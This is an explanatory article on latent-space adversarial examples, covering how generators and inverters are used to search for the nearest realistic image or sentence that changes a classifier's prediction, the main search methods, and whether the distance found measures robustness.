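# Adversarial examples in latent space: searching a generative model for the nearest input that fools a classifier

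## What is an adversarial example in latent space?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model change its answer when a person would see no reason for the change. The familiar kind is a photograph with faint noise added so that an image classifier mislabels it. Latent-space methods instead change the input to a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image or sentence. They search for the smallest change to the list that makes the classifier label the output differently. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) formulated this search for both images and text, and tested it on handwritten digits, photographs of churches and towers, pairs of sentences, and Google's translation service.

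### Classifiers and pixel-space attacks

A classifier f assigns every input x to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and the decision boundary is a surface in that space. If the surface passes close to x, a small change to x can cross it.

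A pixel-space attack searches for such a change in the raw input while limiting its size, usually with a norm. The maximum norm caps the change to any single pixel at some value ε, while the Euclidean norm caps the straight-line distance from the original input x. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's loss J, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered test digits wrong. Projected gradient descent, the main attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one moves the result back to the nearest point within the permitted distance of x. *Adversarial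 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

Both methods fix the size of the change and try to increase the classifier's error as much as possible within that limit. Neither is designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states this explicitly for the fast gradient sign method, which was designed for speed. A latent-space search instead looks for the smallest step that changes the prediction.

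### Generators, latent vectors and the data manifold

Almost none of the points in the 784-dimensional space look like digits, and picking 784 grey values at random gives static. The realistic images occupy a thin region called the data manifold. Nobody can write down an equation for it, but the set of possible outputs of a generator G approximates it. G is a trained network that maps a latent vector z, usually short and drawn from a normal distribution, to one output G(z). Zhao and colleagues used latent vectors of 64 numbers for digits, 100 for sentences and 128 for colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, which contain 12,288 values each.

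A generator's latent space is the space of all its latent vectors. The word "latent" comes from statistics, where it describes a variable that the data do not record; the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks accordingly calls z latent and x observed. If the generator is smooth, a short step in latent space changes the output slightly, for example by thickening a stroke or making a roof more pointed.

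A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator through a contest with a second network. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) pairs the generator with a discriminator, which receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones more accurately and updating the generator to make the discriminator err more often. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, the contest ends when generated samples follow exactly the same distribution as the data and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, but real training falls short of this. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest, not to adversarial examples. A GAN runs only from z to x, so it offers no way to look up the latent vector of an existing photograph.

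A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) trained together in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to the mean gives a latent vector z, which the decoder, or generator, turns back into an input. The training loss penalises poor reconstruction. It also includes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal. As a result, a new vector drawn from the standard normal usually decodes to something sensible.

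A search that starts from an input x needs a latent vector for x. An inverter I, which can be a network or an optimisation procedure, finds this vector. In a VAE, the encoder is the inverter. Zhao and colleagues preferred GANs because VAEs tended to give blurrier images, so they had to train an inverter separately. They trained it to minimise both the gap between x and its reconstruction G(I(x)) and the gap between a random latent vector z and I(G(z)), the vector the inverter recovers from the generator's output. The second gap matters because the search measures distances in latent space.

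### The formal problem

With a classifier f, a generator G and an inverter I in hand, the search for an input x is the following problem:

z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ over all z, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search starts at I(x), the latent vector of x. It generates an image or sentence from each nearby latent vector it tries and runs the classifier on the result. Among the vectors whose outputs change the prediction, z* is the one closest to I(x), and the adversarial example is x* = G(z*). The latent distance, Δz, is ‖z* − I(x)‖.

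The formula depends on the classifier only through its predicted class. Each call to the classifier is a query, and a search that uses only queries is a black-box search, which needs neither the classifier's weights nor its gradients. Zhao and colleagues could therefore attack a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees and has no gradient to follow. The formula doesn't specify how to find z*, so in practice an algorithm has to find it by sampling or optimisation.

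The constraint compares the new prediction with the old one, f(x), rather than with the correct class, so the search needs no labelled data, but x* may not be misclassified. If the search starts from a 5 and moves until the generator produces a proper 3, a classifier that predicts "3" satisfies the constraint even though it is correct. In the strict sense, an on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies on the data manifold and still belongs to its original class. The formula does not enforce this last condition, called label preservation. It also does not guarantee validity, meaning that people recognise the output as a digit or a sentence at all. A looser notion, the unrestricted adversarial example, covers any misclassified input that people label correctly, whether or not it is near an existing input.

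The search's starting point, I(x), also matters because the generator's output there is only approximately x. If the reconstruction is poor enough that the classifier labels it differently from x, then I(x) itself satisfies the constraint and the latent distance is zero, however far x is from the decision boundary.

### Why search there at all

Zhao and colleagues objected to pixel noise because it is unlikely to appear in the inputs a deployed classifier receives. Cameras produce tilted, dim and badly framed pictures, but not noise aligned with a particular network's gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already conceded that their altered images were "unlikely to occur naturally", though they valued them for exposing flaws in the classifier. Pixel distance also tracks meaning poorly. Rotating an image slightly changes many pixel values without changing its content, so a search confined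 to tiny pixel changes will miss a classifier's failures on rotated images. The objection is strongest when the goal is to test how a classifier handles ordinary variation, and weaker when the concern is an attacker, who can submit any file, including one no camera could have produced.

A person can describe the changes that a latent-space search makes. Dimming the vertical stroke of one handwritten 5 made LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify it as a 3. To change an image's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened the roof or narrowed the building.

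The case for searching in latent space is stronger for text, because pixel noise has no direct counterpart in a sentence. A word can't change by an invisible amount the way a grey value can. The methods available in 2017 either erased or swapped words by rule, which often broke the grammar, or needed a person to repair the result. A latent vector can move by any amount, however small, and the decoder turns the new vector into whole words. One of the test tasks was textual entailment, in which a classifier decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a man grilling and the second was "The man is walking his dog." The search changed the second to "The person is walking a dog," and a classifier built on a recurrent network switched from contradiction to entailment, although most readers would still call it a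 contradiction.

### A worked example on a circle

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between searching in input space and searching in latent space. Suppose all possible data lie on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the generator is G(z) = (cos z, sin z), so the latent vector is a single number, the angle z. The classifier assigns points below the horizontal axis to one class and points on or above it to the other. The input is x = (0, −1), the lowest point of the circle, and an exact inverter maps it to the latent value −π/2, or about −1.57.

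The shortest attack in input space goes straight up and reaches the boundary at (0, 0), the centre of the circle, after a distance of 1. But the centre is not a possible data point, and the generator cannot produce it for any z. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar picture, with a curved set of data and a horizontal boundary, and call the point directly above the input "the nearest but impossible".

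A latent-space search can only reach points on the circle. It starts at z = −π/2, where the output is (0, −1). Halfway to the axis, at z ≈ −0.79, the output is about (0.71, −0.71) and the prediction has not changed. The prediction changes at the axis, either at z = 0, where the output is (1, 0), or at z = −π, where it is (−1, 0). Both points are π/2 (about 1.57) from the start in latent space and √2 (about 1.41) from it in a straight line in output space.

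Each of these three numbers is a valid measure of how far x is from a change of class, and each corresponds to a notion of robustness that *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) defines for classifiers in general.

| Notion of robustness | Which points count | How the distance is measured | On the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | any point in input space | straight line in input space | 1 |
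| In-distribution | only outputs of the generator | straight line in input space | 1.41 |
| Latent | only outputs of the generator | length of the step in latent space | 1.57 |

The unconstrained distance is never greater than the in-distribution distance, because every output of the generator is also a point in input space that the unconstrained search could have chosen. The latent distance can be larger or smaller than either, because it is measured in a different space and its scale depends on the generator. For example, Fawzi and colleagues draw the same circle with G(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz). With the same data and classifier, this generator reduces the latent distance from 1.57 to 0.25 and leaves the other two distances unchanged.

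The in-distribution and latent searches can also end at different points, although on the circle they end at the same one. Suppose the circle has a small gap at the top, so that the data form a horseshoe, and the classifier separates left from right. An input at the left tip is then a short straight-line distance from the right tip, which belongs to the other class. In latent space, the nearest change of class is at the bottom of the horseshoe, because the generator's outputs follow the horseshoe and can't cross the gap.

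The latent distance in this table is a true minimum, measured from the exact latent vector of x. For a real photograph, the search starts from the inverter's estimate of the latent vector, and Δz is the length of the shortest step it found that fools the classifier.

### Two other things with similar names

The phrase "latent-space attack" often refers to something else, namely the manipulation of a classifier's own hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input to prediction. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, define latent-space attacks by a model's internal representations, and then list under that heading both attacks on hidden features and attacks that perturb the code of a VAE. The two differ in what they deliver. Someone who adds a vector to a hidden layer and lets the rest of the network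 run may obtain a state that no input could have caused, in which case there is no image to show for it. A latent-space search through a generator always ends with an image or a sentence, which anyone can inspect and feed to another classifier. (Some attacks on hidden features do return an image, by adjusting the pixels until the features move as desired. They still need access to a network's internals.)

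Distances in a hidden layer are also hard to compare, because each classifier has its own layers and training can change their scale. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy perturbed hidden layers during training, networks with unbounded activations ended up with activations so large that the perturbation was negligible. A generator's latent space does not depend on the classifier under test, so searches on two classifiers can start from the same point and use the same distance measure.

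Attacks on generative models are a separate subject, because they target the generative model itself. An attacker might, for instance, alter a photograph slightly so that a VAE encodes it badly and reconstructs a different picture. Fawzi and colleagues mention such attacks only to distinguish them from their own aim, which is to bound the robustness of classifiers on data that a generator produces. A latent-space search also tests the classifier and keeps the generator fixed.

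## How is the nearest fooling latent point found?

Zhao and colleagues randomly sampled latent vectors at growing distances from I(x), the latent vector of the input, until the classifier's prediction changed. Later methods follow the classifier's gradient through the generator, evolve a population of latent vectors, or move along the decision boundary. The choice depends mainly on whether a tester can see the classifier's weights, its class probabilities or only the predicted label. The methods also differ in whether they look for a fooling point close to the input or for any fooling point.

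### Training the generator and the inverter

For images, Zhao and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably than the original. In place of the discriminator, which outputs a probability, it has a critic C, which outputs an unbounded score. Both networks train on one objective, which the critic maximises and the generator minimises:

E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

The critic learns to score real images x high and generated images low, and the generator learns to close the gap. As long as the critic's output cannot change too steeply, the largest gap it can reach measures the Wasserstein distance between the real and the generated data, which is the smallest average distance the generated samples would have to move to become the real ones. A gradient penalty, an extra loss term that Gulrajani and colleagues proposed in 2017, limits the steepness. The code that Zhao and colleagues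 released for the 2018 conference version of their paper builds on Gulrajani's code.

The inverter's loss adds up the two gaps already described, the one between x and its reconstruction and the one between z and its recovered value:

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))]

For images, L measures the second gap as Euclidean distance, and its weight λ is 1. With the first term alone, the inverter could map x to a remote part of latent space where the generator happens to reproduce it, and distances measured from there would mean little. The second term keeps the inverter's outputs close to the region from which the generator's training vectors came.

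The inverter is small because it reuses the critic's features. For digits, it adds two fully connected layers, of 4,096 and 1,024 units, to the critic's last hidden layer. The version for photographs of churches and towers adds three. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the capacities of the generator, critic and inverter to keep training from collapsing. They also found that further adjusting the inverter's latent vector, while keeping the GAN fixed, improved the adversarial examples.

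### Two searches by random sampling

Write z₀ for I(x). The simpler of their two algorithms, iterative stochastic search, works outwards from z₀:

1. Set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random steps with lengths between r and r + Δr. Add each step to z₀, generate the output and query the classifier.
3. If no prediction differs from f(x), increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. Of the latent vectors that changed the prediction, return the one closest to z₀.

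Each round samples N points from a thin shell of width Δr around z₀. Zhao and colleagues set Δr to 0.01, with N = 5,000 for images and N = 100 for sentences. The shells grow outwards, so the search can stop at the first one that contains a fooling point. It may still have missed a closer point in an earlier shell, because 5,000 samples are few in 64 dimensions and can miss a small fooling region. The returned distance is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. The method also needs many queries, 500,000 per unit of latent distance with the image settings.

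Hybrid shrinking search uses fewer queries by starting with a wide range. The lower bound l starts at 0 and the upper bound r starts at a preset limit. The search then proceeds in two phases.

In the first phase, the search draws N steps with lengths between l and r. If any of them change the prediction, it stores the shortest one that does, lowers r to that length and resets l to 0. If none do, it raises l to the midpoint between l and r, so the next N steps fall in the outer half of the range. The phase ends when l and r are less than Δr apart.

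The second phase samples the shell of width Δr just inside r. If it finds a point that fools the classifier, it lowers r to that point's distance; otherwise it lowers r by Δr. After B failures in a row, the search stops and returns the closest fooling point found so far.

Suppose the preset limit is 4. The first round finds a fooling point at distance 2.6, and the second, sampling between 0 and 2.6, finds one at 1.9. The third round, between 0 and 1.9, finds nothing, so l rises to 0.95. A fourth round, between 0.95 and 1.9, finds a point at 1.7, and l drops back to 0. The reset matters because the empty third round made a fooling point below 0.95 less likely but didn't rule one out. Once the bounds meet near, say, 1.62, the second phase checks the shells from 1.61 to 1.62, from 1.60 to 1.61 and so on inwards, until it finds no fooling point in B shells in a row.

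Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search reached similar results to the iterative search about four times faster. They used the hybrid search to compare the robustness of classifiers, and the iterative search for their illustrations of digits, buildings and sentences. The iterative search stops only when it has found an adversarial example. In the pseudocode, the hybrid search can finish without one if its preset limit is too small or none of the early samples fools the classifier, although Zhao and colleagues describe both searches as guaranteed to find one.

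### Sentences and translations

Both algorithms work whether the generator outputs images or sentences. A generator is harder to build for text, though, because a choice between words is discrete and training signals don't pass through it as they pass through grey values. Zhao and colleagues used an adversarially regularised autoencoder, which puts a continuous code between the latent vector and the words. An encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder, which is a recurrent network, turns the code back into a sentence. A generator learns to turn latent vectors into codes that a critic can't distinguish from the codes of real sentences.

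They also added an inverter that maps codes to latent vectors. Its loss again has two parts. One measures the generator's error in recovering a real sentence's code from the inverted vector, and the other measures how far the inverted vectors depart from a normal distribution. A sentence goes through the encoder and then the inverter to give z₀, and each nearby latent vector goes through the generator and then the decoder to give a new sentence.

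They trained these networks on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which holds 570,000 pairs of English sentences written by people. The neighbours of a sentence in this latent space are mostly grammatical, but their meaning can differ from the original. For example, the neighbours of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include sentences about a man playing an acoustic guitar and a man playing an accordion, as well as "A man is playing with an elephant."

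In the entailment task, Zhao and colleagues ran the search against three classifiers, changing only the second sentence of each pair. The first classifier averages word vectors and applies a single layer. The second uses a recurrent network. The third, TreeLSTM, also uses each sentence's grammatical structure and was among the best available. In the pair about the man at the grill, the second sentence is "The man is walking his dog." The word-averaging classifier changed its prediction when this sentence became "The man is walking by the dog." TreeLSTM changed its prediction only when it became "A man is winning a race," which shares little with the original.

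Because Google Translate assigns no classes, Zhao and colleagues replaced the condition f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) with a probing function, a yes-or-no test on an English sentence and its German translation. They then searched for the nearest English sentence that passed the test. They used Google's public interface to query the English-to-German system in service on 15 October 2017.

Zhao and colleagues' first probing function tested whether the German word "stehen" (to stand) appeared in the translation. Starting from "People sitting on the floor," the search found "People standing on the field." This exposed no fault, because the translation is correct. The researchers suggest that finding nearby inputs with a chosen property could help language learners.

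The second probing function tested for an actual error, in which an English sentence has two verbs but its translation has only one. The search started from "A man looks back while laughing and walking," which Google translated with both verbs, and reached "A man is laughing walking down the ground." Google translated this as "Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden" (a man laughs on the floor), leaving out the walking. From several such cases, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the system often dropped English verbs ending in "-ing". They give no count, and the English in this example is odd enough that a human translator might have made a mistake too.

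### Following the gradient through the generator

Random sampling makes no use of direction. If the tester has the classifier's weights, calculus gives the direction in which a step in latent space erodes the prediction fastest. Let sᵢ(x) be the score the classifier gives to class i, let y be its prediction for the original input, and define the margin

m(x) = s_y(x) − max sᵢ(x) over all i ≠ y

The margin is positive while the prediction is still y and negative once it has changed. A small latent step δ changes the generator's output by about Jδ, where J is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every latent coordinate. For the digit generator, J has 784 rows and 64 columns. The change in output alters the margin by ∇ₓm · Jδ, which equals (Jᵀ∇ₓm) · δ. The gradient with respect to the latent vector is therefore

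∇_z m(G(z)) = J(z)ᵀ ∇ₓm(G(z))

The factor ∇ₓm is the pixel gradient that a pixel-space attack would follow, and multiplying it by Jᵀ keeps only the part the generator can produce. Backpropagation computes the product without constructing J.

Following this gradient alone would lead to a fooling point, but not necessarily a near one, so distance has to enter as well. One way is a penalty. The search minimises ‖z − z₀‖² + c · max(0, m(G(z))), and as long as the margin is positive it repeats the update

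z ← z − η [2(z − z₀) + c J(z)ᵀ∇ₓm(G(z))]

where η is the step size. The first term in the brackets pulls z back towards the start, and the second pushes it towards the decision boundary. Once the prediction has changed, only the pull remains, so z settles close to the boundary.

The other way is projection, as in projected gradient descent. The search fixes a radius ρ, updates z by the margin's gradient alone, and after every update moves z back into the ball of radius ρ around z₀:

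z ← Π(z − η J(z)ᵀ∇ₓm(G(z))), with Π(z) = z₀ + (z − z₀) · min(1, ρ/‖z − z₀‖)

One such run shows only whether the search could find a fooling point within ρ. The tester has to repeat the search with smaller and smaller radii to approach the nearest point.

A search with the penalty can get stuck on the circle of radius 1, where G(z) = (cos z, sin z), the input is the lowest point, and z₀ = −π/2. The margin here is the depth below the horizontal axis, so m(G(z)) = −sin z. The pixel gradient at the input points straight down, so moving straight up reduces the margin fastest. But the latent gradient, −cos z, is zero at z₀, because a small step along the circle from its lowest point goes sideways. A gradient search that starts exactly at z₀ therefore never moves unless it first gets a small random push.

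After the push, the outcome depends on c. If u is the distance travelled from z₀, the objective up to the axis at u = π/2 is u² + c · cos u, and its slope is 2u − c · sin u. If c is 2 or less, the search returns to the start. If c is 3, it stops at u ≈ 1.50, just short of the axis, and finds no fooling point. It reaches the axis at u ≈ 1.57, the true minimum, only if c is above π. For a real classifier, nobody knows this threshold in advance, so the tester has to try several values of c.

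On a more complicated boundary, the search can also stop at a point that is closer than its neighbours but farther than a point in another direction. Restarting from different random pushes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Gradient search also doesn't work on a random forest or on the sentence generator, whose decoder breaks the chain of derivatives when it picks a word.

In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) adapt projected gradient descent to latent space. They limit perturbations by their likelihood under random noise, so that the outputs stay plausible. Their framework needs derivatives of the generator but not of the encoder, which only supplies the starting point. It works with autoencoders as well as GANs, and they report that it finds perceptually smaller changes than those Zhao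 and colleagues found. This does not establish that the latent distances are shorter, since each generator has its own scale.

*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) uses gradients to train an encoder–decoder network that turns images into fooling ones, instead of searching for a latent vector. It measures closeness by a penalty on pixels.

### Evolving a population of latent vectors

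An evolutionary search needs neither gradients nor a starting input. It scores a population of random latent vectors with a fitness function, then creates new vectors from the high-scoring ones by swapping segments between two parents and adding random noise. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) applies this search to conditional GANs. The generator in a conditional GAN takes a class label k and a latent vector, and should produce an image of class k for any vector. An image counts as an attack if the classifier assigns it to any other class.

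They attacked two classifiers. One, a simple feed-forward network, recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. The other, a 56-layer residual network, sorted the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 94.4% accuracy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities, and p_k the probability it gives to the intended class. The two fitness functions are

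f₁ = 1 − p₁

f₂ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − p_k

The first rewards general uncertainty. The second, f₂, rewards close probabilities for the top two classes and a low probability for the right one. On f₂, a confident correct answer scores 0, a confident wrong answer scores 1, an even split between the right class and a wrong one scores 1.5, and an even split between two wrong classes scores 2. The search therefore ranks hesitation above confident error, although it found plenty of both.

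Of the 1.5 million digit images generated during the search, 24% were attacks with f₁ and 35% with f₂. For the CIFAR-10 classes, the shares were 58% and 75%. The counts varied widely between classes. With f₂, the search produced 108,399 attacks for the digit 3 but only 1,698 for the digit 9. The evolutionary search found about 28% more attacks on digits and 36% more on objects than a local search that Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran with repeated restarts and the same number of evaluations.

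These percentages are shares of all images generated during the search, not the chance of fooling the classifier from a given input. A population that stays in one fooling region for many generations therefore raises the rate with many similar images. The count is also valid only if the generator always produces the requested class. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that every image was recognisable to the human eye, but report no human ratings.

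The method searches for latent points that fool the classifier, but not for the nearest one, because neither fitness function includes a distance and there is no original input to measure it from. Choosing a starting vector z₀ and subtracting a multiple of ‖z − z₀‖ from the fitness would make the search favor points near z₀, but would add another weight to tune. The method also needs the classifier's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

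### Walking along the boundary

If the service returns only its top label, the tester can still do better than blind sampling. Decision-based search starts from a point that already fools the classifier and moves it towards the original input without letting the label change back. The difficulty is to extract a direction from yes-or-no answers. At a latent vector z_b on the decision boundary, the search draws N small random vectors u₁, …, u_N and queries the classifier at each z_b + σuᵢ, where σ sets the size of the probe. It records φᵢ = +1 if the output fools the classifier and −1 if not, and averages:

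n ≈ (1/N) Σ φᵢ uᵢ

Probes that land on the fooling side add to the average, and the others subtract from it. Components along the boundary mostly cancel, so the average points from the boundary into the fooling region. HopSkipJump, a pixel-space attack from 2020, steps in this direction and then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point nearer the original. It repeats the cycle until it runs out of queries.

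*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) applies HopSkipJump in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator of high-resolution faces. The method, Latent-HSJA, takes a source photograph and a target photograph of another person and encodes each as 18 vectors of 512 numbers. It starts from the target's vectors and minimises their distance to the source's, while ensuring that the classifier still identifies the generated face as the target. Every intermediate image therefore fools the classifier. Because this makes the success rate 100% by construction, the meaningful result is how closely the final face resembles the source.

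The encoder has to preserve the classifier's prediction, or the walk will start or end at a point with the wrong label. Na and colleagues found that fitting a latent vector to each photograph by optimisation overfitted and could make the attack fail, so they used a trained encoder instead. They tested only photographs whose reconstruction kept the original label. A target photograph is not necessary. Among 80,000 random faces from a generator trained on other photographs, the classifier assigned each of 305 of its 307 identities to at least one face, and any of these faces could serve as a starting point.

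The table below gives average LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features, for attacks on the classifier of 307 identities. Lower values mean the result looks more like the source.

| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump on pixels | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.187 | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| Latent-HSJA | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

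The latent search does much better than the pixel search on small query budgets, because its early steps change the face as a whole while the pixel search is still producing a visible blend of noise. The latent search then levels off, and by 20,000 queries the pixel search has overtaken it. The comparison also favors the latent search because Na and colleagues measured its results against the generator's reconstruction of the source rather than the source photograph, so the table leaves out any reconstruction error. They add that the final image sometimes looked wrong even when the latent distance was small.

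With permission, they also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, which could recognize more than 10,000 faces and charged $0.001 per query. Each attack took about 20,000 queries and cost roughly $20. The average LPIPS over five pairs of celebrities was 0.125, clearly worse than the result against their own classifier.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint from May, try to remove the reconstruction error. They encode the source photograph x₀ as z₀ but never submit the bare output G(z) to the classifier. They submit

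x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

which adds to the real photograph only the difference between two generated images. At z = z₀ the difference vanishes and the classifier sees the photograph itself. The price is that the result need not be anything the generator can produce, so the method gives up the guarantee that made latent-space search attractive in the first place. The generator here is the decoder of an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

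The walk comes from CGBA, a pixel-space attack. From a boundary point z_b, the search estimates the direction n and draws a semicircle in the plane that contains n, with the line from z₀ to z_b as its diameter. It then finds a new boundary point on the arc by bisection. No point on the arc is farther from z₀ than z_b is, so the latent distance never grows from one round to the next. The search stops improving when n points directly away from z₀, because the boundary there is perpendicular to the line from z₀. This is true at the nearest boundary point, but also at points that are only locally nearest.

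Khine and colleagues tested the method on 200 ImageNet photographs, or 200 pairs, per classifier. A targeted attack must reach a chosen class, while an untargeted attack can reach any wrong class. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the pixel change for a residual network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Attack and classifier | Search | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
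|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 61.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 | 21.6 |
| | CGBA | 88.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 77.9 |
| | Latent Geometric Chords | 65.9 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 12.8 |
| Untargeted, ViT | HopSkipJump | 28.6 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| | CGBA | 13.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| | Latent Geometric Chords | 11.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Khine and colleagues claim that latent search makes the change to the image six times smaller in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. That is true against CGBA, which barely progresses in this test, but HopSkipJump's change is only about 1.7 times as large as the latent search's. In the untargeted attack on the transformer, CGBA's final change is little more than half the size of the latent search's. The latent search still has a lower LPIPS (0.010 against 0.019), so its larger change is less visible.

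For a given photograph, z₀ is fixed, so adding the difference to the photograph produces a shifted copy of the generator's outputs. The search space therefore has at most k dimensions, where k is the size of the latent vector. Khine and colleagues argue in their preprint that adding the difference expands the space to as many as 2k dimensions, but their proof concerns differences between any two generated images, where z₀ can also vary.

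They also report far better similarity scores on faces than Latent-HSJA's. But their figures for Latent-HSJA are identical to those Na and colleagues published in 2022, and were apparently carried over from tests on a different classifier and different photographs.

Some of the targeted attacks may not rely on labels alone. When the encoded target isn't classified as intended, Khine and colleagues adjust the latent vector by gradient descent on a classification loss, but they don't say which classifier supplies the gradient. If it is the one under test, those attacks required more access to it than a decision-based attack allows.

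### The methods side by side

Random sampling also uses nothing but labels, so a tester without access to the weights can choose between it and a boundary walk.

| Method | What it minimises | What it needs from the classifier | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (Zhao and colleagues) | Latent distance among the points sampled | Predicted labels | The closest fooling sample, an upper bound on the true minimum |
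| Gradient search with a penalty | Squared latent distance plus the weighted margin | Weights or gradients | A locally nearest point, if the weight is large enough |
| Gradient search with projection (Buzhinsky and colleagues) | The margin, within a fixed region around the start | Weights or gradients | A fooling point in that region; the nearest only by repeating with smaller regions |
| Evolutionary search (Nesmachnow and Toutouh) | No distance; it maximises the classifier's confusion | Class probabilities | Many fooling points, near no particular input |
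| Latent-HSJA (Na and colleagues) | Latent distance to the source, with the label held at the target | Predicted labels | A fooling point close to the source, at best locally nearest |
| Latent Geometric Chords (Khine and colleagues) | Latent distance to the source | Predicted labels, apart from some targeted starts | At best a locally nearest point, whose image the generator may be unable to produce |

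## Does the distance found measure robustness?

Zhao and colleagues used the average latent distance to compare the robustness of classifiers. More accurate classifiers generally had longer distances, but they checked the distances only against test accuracy. The average distance also depends on how the generator arranges its latent space. Two generators that produce exactly the same images can give different distances, and even opposite rankings of the same two classifiers.

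### Test accuracy as the yardstick

For digits, Zhao and colleagues ran the hybrid shrinking search from 100 test images, ten of each digit, against LeNet and a random forest of five trees. For textual entailment, they used 1,260 test sentences and the three classifiers already described. They report each classifier's average distance and the share of inputs on which its distance was the largest among the classifiers for that task.

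| Task | Classifier | Average Δz | Share of inputs with the largest Δz | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 1.24 | 0.22 | 90.45% |
| | LeNet | 1.61 | 0.78 | 98.71% |
| Entailment | Word averaging | 0.12 | 0.15 | 62.04% |
| | Recurrent network | 0.14 | 0.18 | 69.60% |
| | TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 0.66 | 89.04% |

Because the shares compare classifiers input by input, a few extreme distances can't determine the result. Zhao and colleagues report that the differences are significant under a sign test (p < 0.0005), so the choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain them. But with only five classifiers, the rankings by distance and by accuracy would match on both tasks one time in twelve even if distance had nothing to do with accuracy.

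A larger experiment on digits gives stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons, and also varied the dropout rate, the share of neurons that training switches off at random. In both cases, the average distance followed a similar trend to test accuracy. They then trained 80 classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation and amount of training data, and found what they call a strong correlation between accuracy and average distance.

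Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that the search can evaluate a black-box classifier without labelled data. The evidence supports that claim if "evaluate" means estimating which classifiers are more accurate, but it doesn't show that the distance measures adversarial robustness. They read a larger distance as stronger robustness, "as is demonstrated by higher test accuracy", which assumes that more accurate classifiers are also more robust. They did not compare the distances with the classifiers' resistance to pixel-space attacks or with any other measure of robustness.

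A proper test needs to compare classifiers where the more robust one is less accurate. Training a network on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, usually makes it much harder to fool with pixel noise but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. If the latent distance were shorter for such a network than for an ordinary one, the distance would reflect accuracy rather than resistance to pixel noise.

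The distance found should be linked to accuracy, because a classifier that makes many mistakes on realistic inputs probably makes one near any given starting point. Robustness on the data manifold is therefore closely related to ordinary generalisation. A perfect classifier changes its prediction only when the generated image changes class, so its latent distance depends on how far apart the classes are. The link fails for a classifier that answers "7" to every image. Its accuracy on digits is about 10%, but the search never finds a fooling point because the classifier's prediction never changes.

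### The same images in different coordinates

On the circle of radius 1, rescaling the latent variable reduced the latent distance from 1.57 to 0.25 without changing the data or the classifier. Requiring latent vectors to follow a standard normal distribution rules out a simple rescaling like this, but it still allows many other ways to rearrange the latent space. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) demonstrates this with a rotation.

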